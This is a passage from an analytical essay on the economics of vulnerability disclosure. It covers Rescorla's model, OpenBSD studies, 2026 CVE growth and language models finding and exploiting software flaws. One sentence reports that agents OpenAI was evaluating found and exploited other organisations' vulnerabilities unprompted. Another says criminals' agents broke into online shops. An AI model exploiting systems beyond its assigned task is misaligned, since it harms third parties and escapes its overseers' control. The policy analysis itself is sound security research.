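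Even that was not enough, because most people would rather suffer a given loss later than now. Suppose that attackers eventually find every flaw, after θ months on average, and that people discount future losses by a fraction d each year. Disclosure then pays only if discovery by attackers is worse than discovery by a friendly researcher by at least

θ × (−ln(1 − d)) / 12

Rescorla's data gave a θ of 48.6 months. The other rows of the table apply the same formula to faster discovery.

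| Average time until attackers find the flaw | Extra damage needed, d = 3% | Extra damage needed, d = 12% |
|---|---|---|
| 48.6 months | 12% | 52% |
| 12 months | 3% | 13% |
| 1 month | 0.3% | 1% |

Rescorla doubted that secret attacks add even 10%, because they tend to be discovered and because most of the damage happens while people put off installing the fix. But if attackers would find the flaw within a month, almost any amount of secret exploitation justifies disclosure. OpenAI and Calif reported the same root cause to PHP on the same day, which suggests that the bottom row is now realistic for some flaws.

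On a mailing list in June 2004, Thor Lancelot Simon objected to Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), saying that in his experience other people were very likely to find the bugs he found. Rescorla replied that how often this happens was an open question that had received too little study. In the paper, he had confined his doubts to the routine publication of new flaws of known kinds. He had also written that research into automatic discovery might well be worthwhile, an exception that matters a good deal now that language models find bugs.

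Language models affect both sides of Rescorla's inequality, though. They raise p_r, which favours disclosure, but they also help attackers turn a published fix into an attack, which raises C_pub.

### OpenBSD's old flaws

Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine* (2006), thought Rescorla's database was too unreliable about when each flaw had entered the code, so they went through OpenBSD's version history by hand. They chose OpenBSD because its developers had long made security a priority, so if its flaws weren't running out, those in other projects probably weren't either.

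One study counted 140 vulnerabilities reported between May 1998 and November 2005. Of these, 87 were already present in the release that began the study. People reported 58 of these old flaws in the first half of the period and 28 in the second (the method drops one). A statistical model estimated that 67.6% of the old flaws had been found by the end, which implies that about 42 remained. The supply was shrinking slowly, since people took at least 2.6 years to report half of the old flaws that came to light during the study.

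Ozment and Schechter say that vulnerability reports don't record how many people searched, for how long or with what skill, so some of the decline in their study may reflect fading interest. Only one of the seven models they tried fitted the data acceptably. *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (Ozment, 2005) had estimated a faster decline from less data, and Ozment later added a note referring readers to the estimate of a slower decline.

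In *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (2010), Clark, Frei and colleagues examined a decade of vulnerabilities and concluded that circumstances outside the software affect how quickly vulnerabilities are found much more than the software's quality does. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues studied OpenBSD up to 2020 and Firefox from 2011 to 2020. They found that both became more secure, but that newer developers did not necessarily write safer code.

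In April 2026, Mozilla fixed more than ten times as many security bugs in Firefox as in an ordinary month of 2025. Shi and colleagues may still have been right about the trend up to 2020, but the jump shows that a falling rate of discovery indicates more about how well current methods are still working than about how many flaws are left. Böhme and Falk's fuzzing model also predicts this, since a method that gives rare bugs a much higher chance of discovery starts a new discovery curve.

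In November 1998 Niels Provos added code to OpenBSD to speed up its recovery of lost network data. Provos (2026) writes in *The day after the zero-days* that this code contained a faulty comparison of signed numbers, which appears to be the flaw that Mythos Preview found in OpenBSD's TCP code. Provos added it six months after the release that Ozment and Schechter used as their starting point, so it was not among the old flaws they tracked, and it remained in the code for two decades after their study.

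### Sparse or plentiful

The value of fixing a bug was also at issue in 2014, when people argued over whether the US government should hoard vulnerabilities for spying or have them fixed. Schneier (2014), in *Should U.S. Hackers Fix Cybersecurity Holes or Exploit Them?*, wrote that the answer depended on how many vulnerabilities there are. If they are sparse, every fix takes away something an attacker might have used. If they are plentiful, American and Chinese searchers will mostly find different ones, so a fix barely slows the next attacker.

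In *Cybersecurity as Realpolitik*, a keynote at the Black Hat security conference, Geer (2014) argued that removing one flaw helps noticeably if there are six, but not if there are six thousand. Threatpost reported his proposal that the US government buy flaws at ten times any other buyer's price and publish them, to empty the world's stock of cyberweapons. The plan makes sense only if the stock is small, and a Lawfare writer suspected in *Reflections on DefCon and Black Hat* that it wasn't.

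Schneier thought that vulnerabilities were plentiful but differed in how easy they were to find. More than one person tends to find the easy ones. Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, went unnoticed for two years, and then two researchers found it independently within two days of each other. Schneier concluded that the government should lean towards fixing vulnerabilities.

Schneier's answer suits language models better than either extreme. A program may contain thousands of flaws, but only those an attacker can find at a worthwhile cost matter to its users. If maintainers and attackers run similar models, their lists will overlap heavily, and fixing a flaw on the maintainers' list is then worth much more than Geer's one in six thousand. This is a reason to fix what a widely available model finds, but it applies much less to a flaw that took a rare expert three months to discover.

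### The records of 2026

If models were finding flaws on a large scale, the public CVE catalogue should show it. Lbath and colleagues analysed its records up to 31 October 2026.

| Measure | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CVE records, January to October | 39,638 | 89,749 |
| Share rated high or critical | 46% | 56% (July to October) |
| Severe bugs at least ten years old, per month, where the age is known | Baseline | 6 to 11 times as many (July to October) |
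| Different finders credited, January to October | 3,987 | 10,326 |
| Records that name an AI system as finder | 268 | 2,290 (January to October) |
| Median time from record to listed attack | 2 to 5 days | 2 to 5 days (records to mid-July) |

The number of vulnerability records issued each month rose from 4,302 in January 2026 to 16,949 in October, or about 550 a day. The number grew for every class of vulnerability. Six issuers (GitHub, VulnCheck, Oracle, the Linux kernel, Chrome and Microsoft) accounted for two-thirds of the increase.

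The cause is much less certain than the increase. In each quarter of 2026, only 2.4 to 2.8% of the records named an AI system as the finder. Growth in these records accounts for about 4% of the rise from 2025. The true share must be larger, because most records don't name a tool, and 57% of the 2026 records named no finder at all. Nearly everybody who reported vulnerabilities to curl in the spring used AI, and a reporter can easily leave that out of the credit. Lbath and colleagues say that the records show when things changed, but not how much of the change is due to language models.

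Some of the growth could come from vendors who had kept quiet about bugs they fixed and now publish records for them. The credits point more towards new tools. Finders whom no earlier record had named received 70% of the credits in 2026, up from 51% in 2025, after the share had fallen for years. That is what one would expect if finding a vulnerability had suddenly become much easier for beginners. (It would also happen if many more people had simply taken up the hobby.)

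The rise in severity also needs careful interpretation. Lbath and colleagues count a record as high or critical if its CVSS score is 7 or more, and they use a US government body's score when the issuer gives none. By that method curl's cookie flaw can count as high, although curl's own maintainers rated it low. But changes in who issues records don't fully explain the rise. With the mix of issuers held at its 2025 proportions, the share of records rated high or critical still climbed every year, from 38% in 2023 to 46% in 2025, and reached 57% in the four months from July 2026. The share was already rising before models found many bugs. Records that name an AI system were no more severe than others from the same issuers, which counts against both the claim that models find mostly trivial bugs and the claim that they specialise in disastrous ones.

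The severity of the bugs varies widely between projects. Curl's confirmed flaws have nearly all been minor, while wolfSSL and the Linux kernel have had plenty of serious ones. The complaint that models find minor, theoretical faults is accurate for curl, which has been tested very thoroughly, follows strict rules and does a fairly limited job. It does not apply to an operating system kernel or a browser, where the code constantly handles untrusted input and a single memory error can be one step towards taking over the machine.

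### Does fixing bug by bug ever finish?

Lbath and colleagues found no sign that the old bugs are running out, at least in the code they could date. Some practitioners expect the flood of bugs to end once people have searched the existing code with these tools. That forecast assumes that the vulnerabilities the tools can find are sparse.

*You can't bug fix your way out of the vulnpocalypse* (2026), by Gaynor, who works for Anthropic, argues that fixing bugs one at a time won't be enough. Gaynor writes that security engineers have no good way to count undiscovered vulnerabilities and tend to assume that the rate of discovery will stay the same. Lbath and colleagues list this post and Stenberg's *Approaching zero bugs?* (April 2026) among the arguments that fixing bug by bug doesn't converge. Curl's record since then supports that argument. The project published more than thirty vulnerabilities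 in its two autumn releases, and the batch from Anthropic three weeks later still contained 41 real problems.

The two GLM-5.3 scans of Conduit suggest that if the maintainers had fixed everything found in one scan, an attacker who then ran the same model once would still have found about 39 vulnerabilities, a third as many as without the fixes. That is a large reduction, but an attacker may need only one vulnerability. More scans would leave fewer to find but would require more reviewing.

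New code also brings new bugs. If a project fixes ten old bugs a month and adds ten new ones, its total stays the same, no matter how many reports its maintainers review.

If fixing bugs one at a time doesn't eventually make them scarce, the alternative is to remove whole classes of bug. Memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent most of the memory errors common in C. At Android, memory errors fell from 76% of vulnerabilities in 2019 to below 20% in 2025. Lbath and colleagues graded fifteen proposed defences against AI-driven bug hunting and called the evidence strong only for this one. That evidence comes from new code, though, and writing new code in Rust leaves the errors in decades of existing C. Models have so far translated only programs of a few thousand lines from C into safe Rust, while curl has about 180,000 lines.

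In October 2026, Michael Catanzaro published a post titled *The era of software quality, or the era of ostriches?* on a blog hosted by the GNOME desktop project. The title implies the opposite position, that maintainers should fix the bugs. That is hard to dispute as far as it goes, because a flaw stays in the code whether or not the maintainers look at it. Lbath and colleagues also cite Catanzaro for the view that AI is not the only cause of the surge.

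Gaynor and Catanzaro disagree less than their titles suggest. A reported flaw is worth fixing, even if there will always be more, provided attackers were likely to find it. But a project that spends all its time on reports has none left for a rewrite, for deleting the code that keeps producing flaws, or for a general fix like Mozilla's locking of shared JavaScript objects.

### Attackers have the same models

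People who want maintainers to read every report usually rely on this argument. Dash (2026) says without qualification that criminals have the same advanced models as everyone else and are finding flaws in all the code that projects share. Valsorda (2026) agrees, but uses the point to argue against giving strangers' reports special treatment.

There is good evidence that attackers could use language models to find and exploit bugs. Lbath and colleagues estimate that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without a company watching, match the scores of closed models on security benchmarks about eight months later. The gap can be shorter. The open-weight GLM-5.3 came out only four months after Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to its partners, and in a test of attacks on browser engines, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 12% of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 14%. GLM-5.3 also built attacks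 on six Firefox releases using only information that was public at each release. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating found and exploited unknown vulnerabilities in other organisations' systems without being told to. Criminals have begun to use agents too. One security company reported in September that agents were breaking into hundreds of online shops at a cost of about 25 dollars each.

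The evidence that attackers are already doing it on a large scale is weaker. Lbath and colleagues studied the list of vulnerabilities under attack kept by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. The median time from CVE record to listing was two to five days in every year from 2022 to 2026, and 24 to 30% of entries were listed on or before the day of the record. Public attack code appeared a median of five days after the record in 2026, later than the one to two days seen from 2020 to 2025.

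Mandiant found that the average time from patch to first known attack fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to five days in 2023, and then to minus seven in 2025, meaning that attacks came a week before the patch on average. But most of that fall happened before language models could find vulnerabilities in real software.

The CISA data can't settle the matter. They cover records only up to mid-July 2026, so they miss the months when the number of records grew fastest, and they leave out attacks that nobody noticed. They also measure how soon attacks come but not how many there are. Lbath and colleagues offer two explanations but can't choose between them. Defenders may have kept up with more and worse findings, or attackers may not yet use these systems widely.

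A third possibility is that attackers don't need new flaws. Google counted 90 vulnerabilities in 2025 that attackers used before a fix existed, about one for every 440 CVE records from the first ten months of that year. Verizon found that organisations had fully repaired only 26% of the vulnerabilities already known to be under attack, so criminals can still exploit old ones. Provos makes a similar argument in Resilient Cyber's interview summary, *You Don't Need a Frontier Model to Find Zero Days*. He showed that a cheaper model can find unknown flaws, but argued that this changes less than the headlines suggest because companies already have more vulnerabilities than they can handle.

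The argument that attackers have access to the same models is therefore strong for some reports and weak for others. If a widely available model finds a flaw that lets a stranger take over a web server, the maintainers should assume that somebody else will find it soon, and the recent attacks on PHP show how serious such a flaw can be. But an attacker who runs a model on curl will also find memory leaks and bugs that need bizarre combinations of options, which are of little use in an attack.

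Open Source Security (2026) concludes that projects should treat low and medium vulnerabilities as ordinary bugs, since a private report takes perhaps ten times as much effort as one in the public tracker. The usual objection is that an attacker can chain several minor flaws into a serious one, but ordinary bugs can be chained too, and a project can raise the severity when somebody demonstrates a chain.

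Open Source Security admits that the tenfold figure is a guess from experience. If it were right, a project like curl, where over 90% of reports are below high severity, could cut its effort by about four-fifths. But Stenberg expects no such saving from curl's switch to public reports.
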